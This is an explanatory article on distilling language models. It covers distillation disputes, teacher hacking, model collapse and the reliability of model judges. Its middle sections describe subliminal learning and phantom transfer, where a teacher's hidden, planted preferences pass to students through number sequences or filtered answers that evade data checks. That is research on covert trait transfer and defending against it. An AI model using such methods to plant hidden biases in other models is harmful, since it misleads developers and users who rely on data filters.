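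None of the three companies named in February had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. The Chinese government did respond to later accusations. Several US agencies issued an advisory on 8 September, which named six Chinese companies according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too. Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate and common, but objects to the unauthorised use of its model.

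It is harder to establish how much the accused companies gained from Claude than whether they used it. Anthropic bases its attributions on internet addresses, account data and similar traces, which could show who sent the requests but not what the resulting models learned from them. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that researchers saw a lack of evidence for American claims about that model, and that some pointed to its technical innovations instead. Measuring the gain would require comparing two versions of the same model, one trained with the disputed exchanges and one without, and only the accused companies could do that.

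## What faults and hidden traits does a student take from its teacher?

A student that copies a teacher's answers also copies its faults. Some are errors in the text that a careful reader could find, such as a wrong date. Others show up only across the whole collection, such as when the teacher writes the same few kinds of answer over and over. Since 2025, researchers have also given students a preference for cats or for a particular politician by training them on data in which no reader could find that preference. Developers often have a second model check training data, but how much this helps depends on the kind of fault.

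### Copying the teacher too closely

The effect of a teacher's errors on a student is hard to measure because most open-ended instructions have no agreed right answer. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using a third model, the oracle, as the ground truth. The oracle was a version of Google's T5 with 3 billion parameters. In the main experiment, it wrote summaries of 25,000 news articles. A teacher with 800 million parameters and a student with 250 million both trained on these summaries, and each became an imperfect copy of the oracle. The student then trained for 50 passes on the teacher's summaries of 200,000 articles, matching the teacher's probabilities for each next token.

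All three models assign probabilities to text, so the researchers could measure the distance between any two of them. Their main measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. It is zero when two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. Using articles kept out of training, the researchers tracked the student's distance from the teacher and its distance from the oracle, which stood for true quality.

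The student first moved closer to the oracle. After many passes it was moving away from the oracle while still getting closer to the teacher. Tiapkin and colleagues call this teacher hacking. In ordinary overfitting, a student memorises its training data and gets worse at imitating the teacher on new articles. Here the student kept getting better at it, so a developer who could compare the student only with its teacher would have seen steady progress.

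For example, suppose the oracle opens 70% of its summaries with a person's name, the teacher opens 80% that way, and the student starts at 50% (these figures are invented). As the student moves from 50% towards the teacher's 80%, it matches the oracle at 70% and then rises above the oracle's rate.

Close imitation of the teacher did not always do harm, so that explanation is incomplete. When the teacher or the student wrote new summaries for every pass, the student kept getting closer to both the teacher and the oracle. The harm appeared only after many passes over a fixed set of answers, and one to three passes were safe.

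The variety of the data seems to matter most. When Tiapkin and colleagues kept the number of summaries constant but used a fifth as many articles, with five summaries of each, the damage got worse. The same change made almost no difference in translation, which they attributed to the short, similar sentences in that dataset. Keeping all the prompts and collecting two or three answers to each reduced the damage. So did mixing in text that the student had just written. With 10% of such text, the distance from the oracle levelled off, and with 50%, the effect disappeared.

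These were small models, and the student saw the teacher's probabilities. A developer who has only the teacher's text can still collect more varied prompts, ask for several answers to each and stop training after a few passes. The teacher and student had different sizes, so the experiments did not need a shared base model, meaning the same trained weights as a starting point. But none of these practices corrects the teacher's errors, and a student that copies the teacher perfectly will have the same ones.

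### Checking answers for errors

Removing the teacher's errors requires finding them first. A program can find them in mathematics and code, and DeepSeek used this approach to discard R1's wrong solutions. For other answers, a second model can catch a summary that contradicts its article or an incorrect sum, but it will miss any mistakes it shares with the teacher.

Discarding all of a teacher's feedback on problems it failed to solve can also waste feedback that would help the student. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) studies a method in which the student writes solutions, the teacher marks them token by token, and the developer stores the marks and reuses them throughout training, which makes the teacher's faults persist. The researchers first trained a student only on problems the teacher had solved, then used the result to decide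 how much weight to give each stored solution. This improved results in mathematics and programming by up to 2.7 percentage points over the unweighted method.

A provider may also put faults into its answers on purpose. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) looks for ways to rewrite a teacher's reasoning so that a student trained on it loses a lot of accuracy while the teacher loses almost none. If the final answers stay right, the rewritten text will pass a filter that checks only final answers against ground truth. That would be a serious weakness for developers who rely on this filter, which is otherwise the best they have.

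### Losing the rare answers

Even correct answers can contribute to a loss of variety. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the decline of generative models when each new generation trains increasingly on output from earlier ones. Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known demonstration in 2024. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes their finding as a gradual loss of information about the real data.

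Rare answers are lost first. If a teacher gives a certain answer once in 1,000 times, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 sampled answers will not include it. If they don't, a student that reproduces those samples exactly will never give that answer, and a third model trained on the student cannot learn it either.

The same thing happens to a bell curve. Suppose each generation draws n samples from the previous curve and fits a new one, using the average squared distance from the sample mean as its variance. This estimate is slightly too small on average, so after t generations the expected variance is

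σ²(1 − 1/n)^t,

where σ² is the original variance. With 100 samples per generation, 37% of the variance is left after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes the end point as a distribution concentrated on a single value. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) adds that biased estimates speed up the process. Training only on a teacher's most probable answer, as Kim and Rush did in translation, is probably a bias of this kind, because it favours common wording. Sampling answers, as Peng and colleagues did, should preserve more variety.

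The early experiments mostly threw away the old data at each step. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compared this with adding each generation's output to a growing collection that included the original real data. Replacing the data led towards collapse, while accumulating it avoided collapse in models of several sizes and types. The paper also proves that for linear regression, a simple statistical model, the error grows with every generation if data are replaced but stays below a fixed limit if they accumulate. If every batch is the same size, the tenth synthetic batch makes up only one eleventh of the collection, so its errors have much less influence than if it were the only training data.

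Other researchers dispute how far keeping real data in the training set prevents collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites one result where collapse persists even when developers mix real and synthetic data, and an argument that accumulating data across generations only delays it. On that view, each generation needs fresh real data. The two sides partly measure different things, since an error can stop growing but remain higher than it would be with real data alone. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* still recommends keeping a high share of real data, and says that collapse typically appears within a few generations without enough fresh real data.

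Most distillation involves one step from teacher to student, so a single student like Alpaca is not an example of collapse in this sense. The chain is longer when the teacher was trained on web pages written by older models, which is increasingly hard to avoid. The teacher and student don't need to share a base model for this to happen, because answers missing from the teacher's output are missing for any student trained on it.

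A second model is a poor defence here. It usually evaluates answers one at a time, and each may be excellent, so it cannot detect what the collection lacks. It can only remove answers, and if it tends to reject unusual ones, it will make the collection narrower. A developer would do better to compare the whole collection with human writing and then add human examples or more varied prompts.

### A preference passed on through numbers

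Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a teacher can pass on a preference through data that appear unrelated to the preference, an effect they called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*.

They gave a model a hidden instruction, such as to love owls and think about them all the time, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. It did this 30,000 times. They threw out malformed answers, such as any that contained words, and kept 10,000 of the rest. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on these sequences without the hidden instruction. A control student trained on numbers from a model that had never had the instruction. (In the original experiments, according to *Slow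 Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), the format filter removed 23–38% of the number data.)

The effect can be large, but it varies by preference and by model. With Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers about politicians, while the student trained on numbers from a teacher that favored Trump named him in about 78%. Preferences for politicians passed on more strongly than preferences for animals. Some students, including those whose teachers favored elephants, dogs or tigers, even became less likely to name their teacher's animal. The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma than in Qwen, and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral.

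Van der Weijden and colleagues also replaced the numbers with chess moves. The student still picked up the preference, though generally more weakly. They did not check that the moves were legal, and many were not, which may have added noise. Shorter numbers made the effect stronger, although the team had expected single digits to leave less room for a hidden signal than three-digit numbers. They suggest that using fewer different tokens may concentrate the signal.

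### Why the same starting weights matter

The effect also appears in a much simpler experiment. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeats a test from the original study in which a small network, the teacher, learns to recognise handwritten digits. The teacher has ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. A student with the same starting weights trains only to match the three spare outputs, on images of random noise, and learns to classify digits without ever seeing one. The student of Hinton and colleagues, which learned to recognise a 3, had not seen a 3 either, but it had been trained on other digits.

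Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the shared starting weights. As Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise the argument, training on a teacher's outputs moves such a student in a direction aligned with the teacher, under suitable conditions. A simplified version starts with a small change Δ to the shared weights, which gives the teacher its trait. On any input, this shifts the teacher's output by about JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. One small training step to reduce the squared difference between the two outputs changes the student's weights by

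η JᵀJΔ,

where η sets the size of the step. To see whether this step points the same way as the teacher's change, one multiplies the two together:

Δ · η JᵀJΔ = η ‖JΔ‖².

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the change that gave the teacher its trait. If that change shifted the teacher's output on the input, the student moves at least partly in the same direction. This is true whether the input is a news article, a list of numbers or random noise. The guarantee doesn't hold for a student with different starting weights, because its J is different.

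The argument covers one small step and gives no minimum size for the effect. It also assumes that the trait is in the teacher's weights, but the teachers in the reproduction had only an instruction in their prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that such an instruction works roughly like a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its answers towards a trait. On this account, the student learns to reproduce that vector. The paper found that a model's vectors helped to predict its own outputs more reliably than another model's outputs, which fits the weaker effect between different models.

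It also found that traits that steering could not induce, including a liking for frogs and rabbits, did not pass to the student. Feng and colleagues later got both preferences to transfer in Qwen2.5-7B by adjusting how fast the student learned. A failed transfer may therefore only mean that the training settings were wrong.

### More data can strengthen hidden traits

Van der Weijden and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small correction to them. The correction's rank is the number of independent directions it can use in each weight matrix. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argued that the effect is a by-product of this method. The first results of Feng and colleagues seem to support this. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 correction named the cat as its favourite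 animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student that could change all its weights.

With 500,000 sequences, however, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. Tang and colleagues found transfer with full fine-tuning in a much smaller model as well. So LoRA makes the effect easier to produce but is not necessary.

Feng and colleagues found that other ways of restraining a student, such as penalties on large weight changes, also strengthened the transfer. They suspect that learning to like cats requires only a simple change to the model, and that restraint favours simple changes. For students with high-rank corrections, 40 passes over 10,000 sequences strengthened the transfer less than two passes over 25,800 different ones.

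A developer who follows the advice of Tiapkin and colleagues to use more distinct answers gets protection against teacher hacking, but also passes on the teacher's hidden preferences more strongly. Both results make sense if varied data make the student a closer copy of the teacher as a whole.

### When teacher and student have different bases

Many black-box pairings use unrelated models, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA, so it matters how much of the effect remains when teacher and student don't share a base model. Researchers have now tested this with skills as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model trained to count letters answered ordinary Alpaca instructions, and students trained on those answers then took a letter-counting test.

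| What the researchers measured | Same base as teacher | Different base |
|---|---|---|
| Answers naming the cat as favourite, after one million number sequences (Feng and colleagues) | 57–80% | a few percent |
| Letter-counting accuracy after training on ordinary answers (*Beyond Owls*) | 59.8% (control 26.6%) | 9.5% (control 9.3%) |
| Median rise in the probability of the teacher's animal, among runs that beat every control (Tang and colleagues) | 35.3 points | 0.8 points |

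In the letter-counting test, Nvidia's Nemotron, the student whose base model differed from the teacher's, learned nothing about counting from Qwen's ordinary answers. It was able to learn the task, since it reached 80.9% when the researchers trained it on letter counting directly.

The other two rows show that traits can pass between models with different bases. Feng and colleagues' Llama student, which had a different base from its teacher, had never named the cat in 1,000 answers before training, so even a few percent is a real change. Tang and colleagues worked with models as small as 160 million parameters, some of which differed only in their random starting weights or the order of their training data. Among pairs that differed in both, one run gained 61 points and 19% of runs beat every control, compared with 97% for pairs with the same base. Many of their strongest results between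 different models came after training long enough to harm the students' general language skills.

Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for a shared base model when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities. But for a developer who trains on text alone, strong transfer through unrelated data is mainly a risk when the teacher and student share a base. A shared base is common inside a company that builds new models from its old ones. It could also occur when customers fine-tune a closed model through its developer's interface, as Cloud and colleagues did with GPT-4.1.

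### What a filter can find

An unrelated student can pick up more from ordinary language than from numbers. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) found that students copy their black-box teachers' patterns of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. Few readers would notice these patterns, but they identified a student's teacher better than shared phrases did.

Students can acquire a teacher's opinions in a similar way. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment called phantom transfer, in which a teacher with a hidden preference for a country, a religion or a politician answers the Alpaca instructions. The researchers remove every answer that mentions the subject, and a model that has been told the subject also checks for subtle hints. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquire the preference, including students from other model families.

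Later work found that the filter had missed some clues. In the data from the teacher that favoured Catholicism, about one answer in 200 contained a word such as "grace", "reverence" or "discernment". Feng and colleagues had a newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, check a sample with the same instructions. It rejected about half of the answers with such words and 2% of the others. When they filtered a new set of answers with Gemini, rank-1 students named Catholicism about half as often as before. This was a single run, but it suggests that a better filter can reduce this kind of transfer without removing it.

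Number sequences contain almost nothing for a filter to detect. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5. A more powerful classifier might do better, but a model that checks the numbers for meaning has nothing to flag.

The filter in the phantom transfer experiments targeted a known preference, but most developers don't know which preference to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that existing methods of prevention also need this knowledge. One of them, inoculation prompting, adds the teacher's hidden instruction to the student's training examples. A developer who buys answers from a closed model does not know whether the model has such an instruction. Choosing a teacher with a different base model from the student's requires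 no such knowledge and should weaken the effect, at least for data like number sequences.

Tests of the finished student can also miss traits it took from its teacher. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal, but mentioned the teacher's favourite in answers to everyday questions. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* cites a finding that a trait can disappear when the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) differs between training and testing. Testers should therefore ask the student varied questions under the system prompt its users will get.

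Researchers planted the traits in all these experiments. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cautions that biases which arise naturally in training may transfer differently, so the 78% for Trump can't be used to estimate how much of its ordinary leanings a commercial teacher passes on. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher can also pass on hidden traits as a judge, even when the student trains only on its own answers and the judge's scores.

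## How closely do model verdicts and scores match those of people?

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with people over 80% of the time about which of two chatbot answers was better, as often as people agreed with each other. Researchers still cite this result when they use a model in place of human judges. The figure is accurate, but it excludes ties, and many of the remaining comparisons were easy because the chatbots differed so much in ability. Later studies have found agreement ranging from near-perfect to worse than chance, depending largely on what the model has to assess.

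### The votes behind "over 80%"

Zheng and colleagues described three formats for a verdict. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. In reference-guided grading, it also sees a reference answer, which helps mainly with mathematics. Pairwise comparison requires many more judgments as the number of chatbots grows, since 6 chatbots form 15 pairs and 60 form 1,770. Single-answer grading needs only one score per answer but can miss small differences, and its scores are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when a developer changes the judge.

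Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared answers to the 80 two-part questions of MT-Bench. In one question, the first part is to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, and the second is to rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. The answers came from GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. The labellers were paid about $35 an hour, judged at least 20 questions each, and cast around 3,000 votes in total. Zheng and colleagues took another 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, their website where anyone can put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer.

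GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order. If its verdict changed, Zheng and colleagues recorded a tie. The results for the first part of each MT-Bench question were as follows.

| Who is compared | Ties | Agreement | Expected by chance | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a labeller | left out | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Two labellers | left out | 81% | 50% | 0.62 |
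| GPT-4 and a labeller | included | 66% | 33% | 0.49 |
| Two labellers | included | 63% | 33% | 0.45 |

The last column applies the kappa formula to the paper's chance levels. In the first row, for example, this gives (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. These figures are simpler than Cohen's kappa because the chance levels assume that every possible verdict is equally common.

GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other in both halves of the table, which supports that part of the claim. The "over 80%" figure holds only when ties are left out. Leaving them out removed 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and the labellers, presumably the hardest ones, where a person saw no difference or GPT-4 gave no clear verdict. With ties included, people agreed with each other slightly more often than with GPT-4 on the second part of the questions (67% against 66%).

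Leaving out ties also makes an inconsistent judge look better. On the Chatbot Arena votes without ties, GPT-3.5 agreed with people 83% of the time, Claude v1 84% and GPT-4 87%. With ties included, those figures fell to 54%, 53% and 64%. GPT-3.5 and Claude changed their verdicts more often than GPT-4 when the answers swapped places, so more of their comparisons became ties and were left out of the first calculation. GPT-4 gave a clear verdict that matched a clear human vote in about 55% of all the comparisons, GPT-3.5 in 42% and Claude in 40%. A Vicuna-13B that Zheng and colleagues had trained on 20,000 Arena votes reached 85.5% agreement without ties, but only 56.8% with them.

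### Did GPT-4 agree with people better than people did?

Part of the gap between GPT-4's 85% agreement with people and people's 81% agreement with each other comes from how the paper defines agreement, as an appendix explains. Suppose three labellers vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so agreement among people is 33%. If GPT-4 votes A, it agrees with two of the three labellers, or 67%. A judge that usually sides with the majority can therefore match people better than they match each other, even if its judgement is no better than theirs.

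The appendix also compares single labellers with the majority vote, which gives an upper limit for any judge. A labeller agreed with the majority 90% of the time with ties excluded and 81% with them included. GPT-4's figures of 85% and 66% are 5 and 15 points lower. The limits may be a little too high, because where only one or two people voted, a labeller's own vote was probably much of the majority.

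Agreement, still excluding ties, also rose with the gap in quality between the two chatbots, from 70% when they were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was far stronger. LLaMA-13B had no chat training and won at most 15% of its comparisons in any category, so almost any judge could have placed it last. A developer comparing this week's student model with last week's is likely to be near the 70% end, where agreement corrected for chance is only 0.40.

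Researchers still use these votes to test judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which describes MT-Bench as the most widely used benchmark for judges, tested models as recent as GPT-5.4 on 2,391 of the expert comparisons. But chatbots from early 2023 wrote the answers, so a good result is weak evidence that a judge can tell which of two strong answers from 2026 is better.

A ranking can be correct even when many individual verdicts are wrong, and in the 2023 study the win rates GPT-4 gave the six chatbots closely followed those from people. Suppose that model A is better than model B on 60% of questions, and that the judge is right 75% of the time, with its errors falling at random. A then wins 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55% of the verdicts. The order is still correct, but A's lead has shrunk from 20 points to 10. With 80 questions, B would finish ahead about one time in six. If the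 errors favour one of the models, adding questions won't remove the bias.

### G-Eval's method for giving scores

Rating is harder than judging in one respect, because a rater has no second answer to compare with. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) proposed a four-step method for getting better scores from a model and tested it against human ratings.

1. A researcher describes the task and one criterion. For the coherence of a news summary, on a scale from 1 to 5, the description explains that the sentences should build on each other to form an organised whole.

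2. The model writes its own evaluation steps from this description. For coherence, GPT-4's steps were to find the article's main points, check whether the summary presents them clearly and in a logical order, and then assign a score.

3. The model receives the description, the steps, the article and the summary, followed by a form with a blank space after the word "Coherence". It fills in a number.

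4. The final score is an average of all the numbers that the model could have entered, weighted by their probabilities:

score = Σ p(s_i) × s_i,

where s_i is a possible score and p(s_i) is the model's probability of giving it.

In one example from the paper, a summary of an article about the footballer Andros Townsend scored 2.59 for coherence. Hypothetical probabilities of 6%, 42%, 41%, 9% and 2% for the scores from 1 to 5 would produce that number, because 0.06 × 1 + 0.42 × 2 + 0.41 × 3 + 0.09 × 4 + 0.02 × 5 = 2.59. Without this weighting, the summary would get its most likely score, a 2.

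Liu and colleagues added the weighting because models tended to give most of the texts the same score, such as 3, and answered in whole numbers even when prompted for decimals. Both tendencies produce many ties, which hide small differences in quality.

Liu and colleagues could not get token probabilities from GPT-4, so they asked it for each score 20 times at temperature 1 and averaged the answers. With the invented probabilities above, such an average would typically be off by about 0.18 points. That is precise enough to separate a poor summary from a good one, but two summaries with true scores of 2.5 and 2.6 could easily be ranked in the wrong order.

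### How well G-Eval's scores matched human ratings

The main test used SummEval, a collection of news summaries that people had rated on four criteria. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each method's scores and the human ratings.

| Method | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.128 | 0.115 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.165 |
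| UniEval | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 | 0.474 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.440 | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.401 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 | 0.514 |

ROUGE-L is the measure of shared wording on which Alpaca had beaten GPT-4 in the work of Peng and colleagues. UniEval is a much smaller model that its developers trained specifically to evaluate text. (The four figures for G-Eval with GPT-4 actually average 0.536. The paper does not explain the difference.)

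G-Eval's improvement is large compared with ROUGE-L but small compared with UniEval, although Liu and colleagues describe the improvement over earlier methods as large. About half of the gain over UniEval comes from relevance. The paper also reports Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings place in the same order minus the share they place in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, G-Eval's tau of 0.418 means that it put about 71% of pairs of summaries in the same order as people did, compared with 69% for UniEval and 56% for ROUGE-L. Guessing would give 50%.

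Most of G-Eval's success seems to come from GPT-4 itself. Removing the self-written steps or the probability weighting lowered the average correlation by less than 0.02, but replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 lowered it by 0.11, to below UniEval's. The stronger model mattered less on a collection of chatbot replies, where G-Eval reached 0.588 with GPT-4 and 0.585 with GPT-3.5, both far above UniEval's 0.417. It mattered more for detecting claims in a summary that the article did not support, where G-Eval reached 0.611 with GPT-4 and 0.461 with GPT-3.5.

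### Twenty tasks in 2024

Neither paper could show whether these results carry over to other kinds of judgment. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with people on 20 datasets containing over 70,000 items in total. The models are now outdated, but few later studies have covered so many kinds of task.

GPT-4o had the highest or joint-highest average agreement with people, with a kappa of 0.28 where people had sorted items into categories and a Spearman correlation of 0.50 where they had given grades. Agreement varied greatly between tasks. Where several people had judged each item, Bavaresco and colleagues also estimated how well one person's judgment matches the group's combined judgment.

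| Task | GPT-4o and people | One person and the group |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the answer that follows an instruction | kappa 0.84 | |
| The same, with deliberately misleading wrong answers | kappa 0.58 | |
| Grading recipes | correlation 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Grading news summaries (NewsRoom) | correlation 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Grading English–German translations (2020) | correlation 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Grading chatbot replies (Topical-Chat) | correlation 0.26 | 0.56 |
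| Labelling chatbot conversations for safety (DICES-990) | kappa −0.24 | 0.27 |

On recipes, GPT-4o matched the group better than a single person did, which is possible for the same reason as in the example of the three labellers. On safety, it agreed with people less often than chance. Part of the low agreement arose because models refused to label sensitive material or gave an explanation instead of a label, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced those responses with random labels. But random labels should pull kappa towards zero, so they cannot explain a negative value. GPT-4o must have judged safety differently from the annotators on at least some of the conversations.

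The G-Eval paper also used three of these datasets, though it reported a different measure for one of them, QAGS. On the other two, SummEval and Topical-Chat, GPT-4o's correlations were 0.35 and 0.26, compared with 0.514 and 0.588 for G-Eval, which used the older GPT-4 of 2023. Bavaresco and colleagues gave the models the instructions written for human annotators and told them not to explain their answers, whereas G-Eval used a prompt designed for the purpose and averaged 20 responses. The difference in prompts doesn't obviously explain the gap, because Bavaresco and colleagues also tried worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and rewording, and none gave a consistent gain. The two papers may also have calculated the correlations differently. A correlation published for one model on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to what another team will get on the same data.

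All the models matched non-experts better than experts on graded tasks. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts and models both rely on surface features while experts apply stricter criteria, but they did not test this. The models also matched people better on human-written text than on machine-written text, but a developer evaluating a student model needs judgments of machine-written text.

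### Judges of 2025 and 2026

Current model judges closely match people on simple ratings. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with several prompts and rating scales. Ten people had rated each of 501 sentences for positive or negative feeling, and 15 people had rated each of 521 sentences for toxicity, on a scale from 1 to 7. The judges' average ratings differed from the human averages by only 0.11 points. Ratings that are too high and too low cancel out in that figure, so the typical error on a single sentence was larger, at 0.37 points for feeling and above 0.5 points for toxicity in 83% of the set-ups. This is still close agreement on a seven-point scale, but Grok 4.1 had written the sentences to cover different levels of feeling or toxicity, and the extreme ones are easy to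 rate.

In a second test, the judges saw 600 answers to difficult exam questions together with the correct answers, and decided whether each was right. They were 96.5% accurate on average. This figure depends partly on the judges' own verdicts, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated a verdict as true whenever at least 90% of their 60 judge set-ups agreed on it, and settled only the remaining 47 items by hand.

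Other recent comparisons involve harder judgments. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge and six people decided whether chatbot responses broke a given rule. In *PRBench* (2025), judges and experts checked answers to professional questions against expert-written criteria. *GDPval* (2025) used a specially trained grader to choose between pieces of professional work that might take an expert over an hour to compare. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) used a judge to score analyses of business cases.

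| Study | Measure | Judge and people | People and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | same verdict (kappa) | 86.7% (0.71) | 88.9% (0.76) |
| *PRBench*, with GPT-4.1 as judge | kappa | 0.605 | 0.589 |
| *GDPval* | same choice | 66% | 71% |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | scores within 10 percentage points | 40% | 46.7% |

In all four studies the judge agrees with people about as closely as people agree with each other, as GPT-4 did in 2023. But agreement between people varies a great deal from task to task. A judge that matches people on EUDAIMONIA's rules will give the same verdict as a person nearly nine times in ten, while one that matches them on business cases will differ from a given person by over ten points on more than half of the scores. A claim that a judge is "as good as people" is therefore of little use without a figure for how closely people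 agree.

Model judgments tend to match people's more closely when the criteria are clearer. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with graduate annotators 90–93% of the time when sorting answers into three categories, with a kappa of 0.82 to 0.88. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a detailed list of criteria raised the correlation between a model judge's scores and those of finance experts from 0.20 to 0.62.

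Even with the list, the judge in FrontierFinance consistently scored the models' work higher than the experts did. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored all four models it graded 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points higher than the annotators did. If a judge raises every model's score by the same amount, this doesn't affect comparisons between models, but the difference matters when a developer compares a model's score with a fixed pass mark or with the work of people.

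### When high agreement means nothing

Raw agreement can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other, as in the example of two judges who both usually pick model A. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge agreed with the researchers on 102 of 105 decisions about whether a response described something faithfully. But it had called every response faithful, so it missed all three that the researchers had found inaccurate.

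The judge called all 105 responses faithful, and the researchers agreed on 102 of them, or 97.1%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is nevertheless zero, because the agreement expected by chance from a judge that always answers "faithful" is also 97.1%.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies that report how often judges agreed with medical experts, and found rates from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%, close to the headline figure of 2023. One of these studies is a less extreme case, with 80% agreement but a kappa of only 0.59, because one category was much more common than the others. In medicine, the rare category is often the one that matters, such as an answer that could harm a patient.

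A more basic problem is that most researchers never compare their model judges with people. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite a recent analysis of text-generation papers, which found that fewer than 8% of studies using a model as judge had explicitly made this check.

### Judges that agree with each other

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about treating agreement among several model judges as a sign of accuracy, as some developers do. In the study, GPT-5.4 assessed 22 cases on freedom of expression from the European Court of Human Rights. In such cases the Court asks whether the state interfered with the applicant's freedom, and whether the interference was lawful, had a legitimate aim and was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students and three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4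 Pro) rated from 1 to 5 how comprehensively GPT-5.4 had dealt with each of these steps, using the Court's own reasoning as the standard.

Raina and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement but also works for graded scales and more than two raters. The three models agreed with each other far more (0.41) than the three students did (0.09). But the models' ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 for Claude, 0.24 for DeepSeek and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges were reliable but not a valid substitute for people, because their consistency reflected a pattern shared by models.

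The students' low alpha may understate how closely they agreed. Their ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but most were near the top of the scale, so much of that agreement counts as chance when alpha is calculated. Raina and colleagues make this point, and also note that the students and the judges ranked the three tested prompts in the same order.

The noise in the students' ratings also limits how well any judge could match them. If r is the reliability of one rater, the average of k raters has a reliability of

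k r / (1 + (k − 1) r).

With r = 0.09 and k = 3, this is about 0.23. A perfect judge could be expected to reach a correlation of at most the square root of that, or roughly 0.48. (Using alpha for r is an approximation.) Against that limit, GPT-5.5's 0.33 is respectable, but Claude's 0.16 is poor. The gap between judges and students on comprehensiveness may therefore come as much from noise in the students' ratings as from the judges' bias. The pattern also did not appear when the same raters scored how concise each assessment was, with an alpha of 0.08 for the judges and 0.11 for the students.

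The study is small and does not prove that the judges were wrong, but it does undermine the practice of checking one model with another. A developer with only the three models' ratings would have seen moderate agreement among them and could not have told how weakly they were related to the students' view.

A judge can match people's average scores well even when the people disagree with each other. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), three people with a background in German tax law graded statements about it, with low agreement of 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect. By the formula above, the average of three such graders has a reliability of about 0.63. An automated grader's scores followed the average human scores well, with a Kendall's tau of 0.72. Averaging several people's grades removes much of the noise, so a fair test compares a judge with a group when the budget allows.

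### Are people the right standard?

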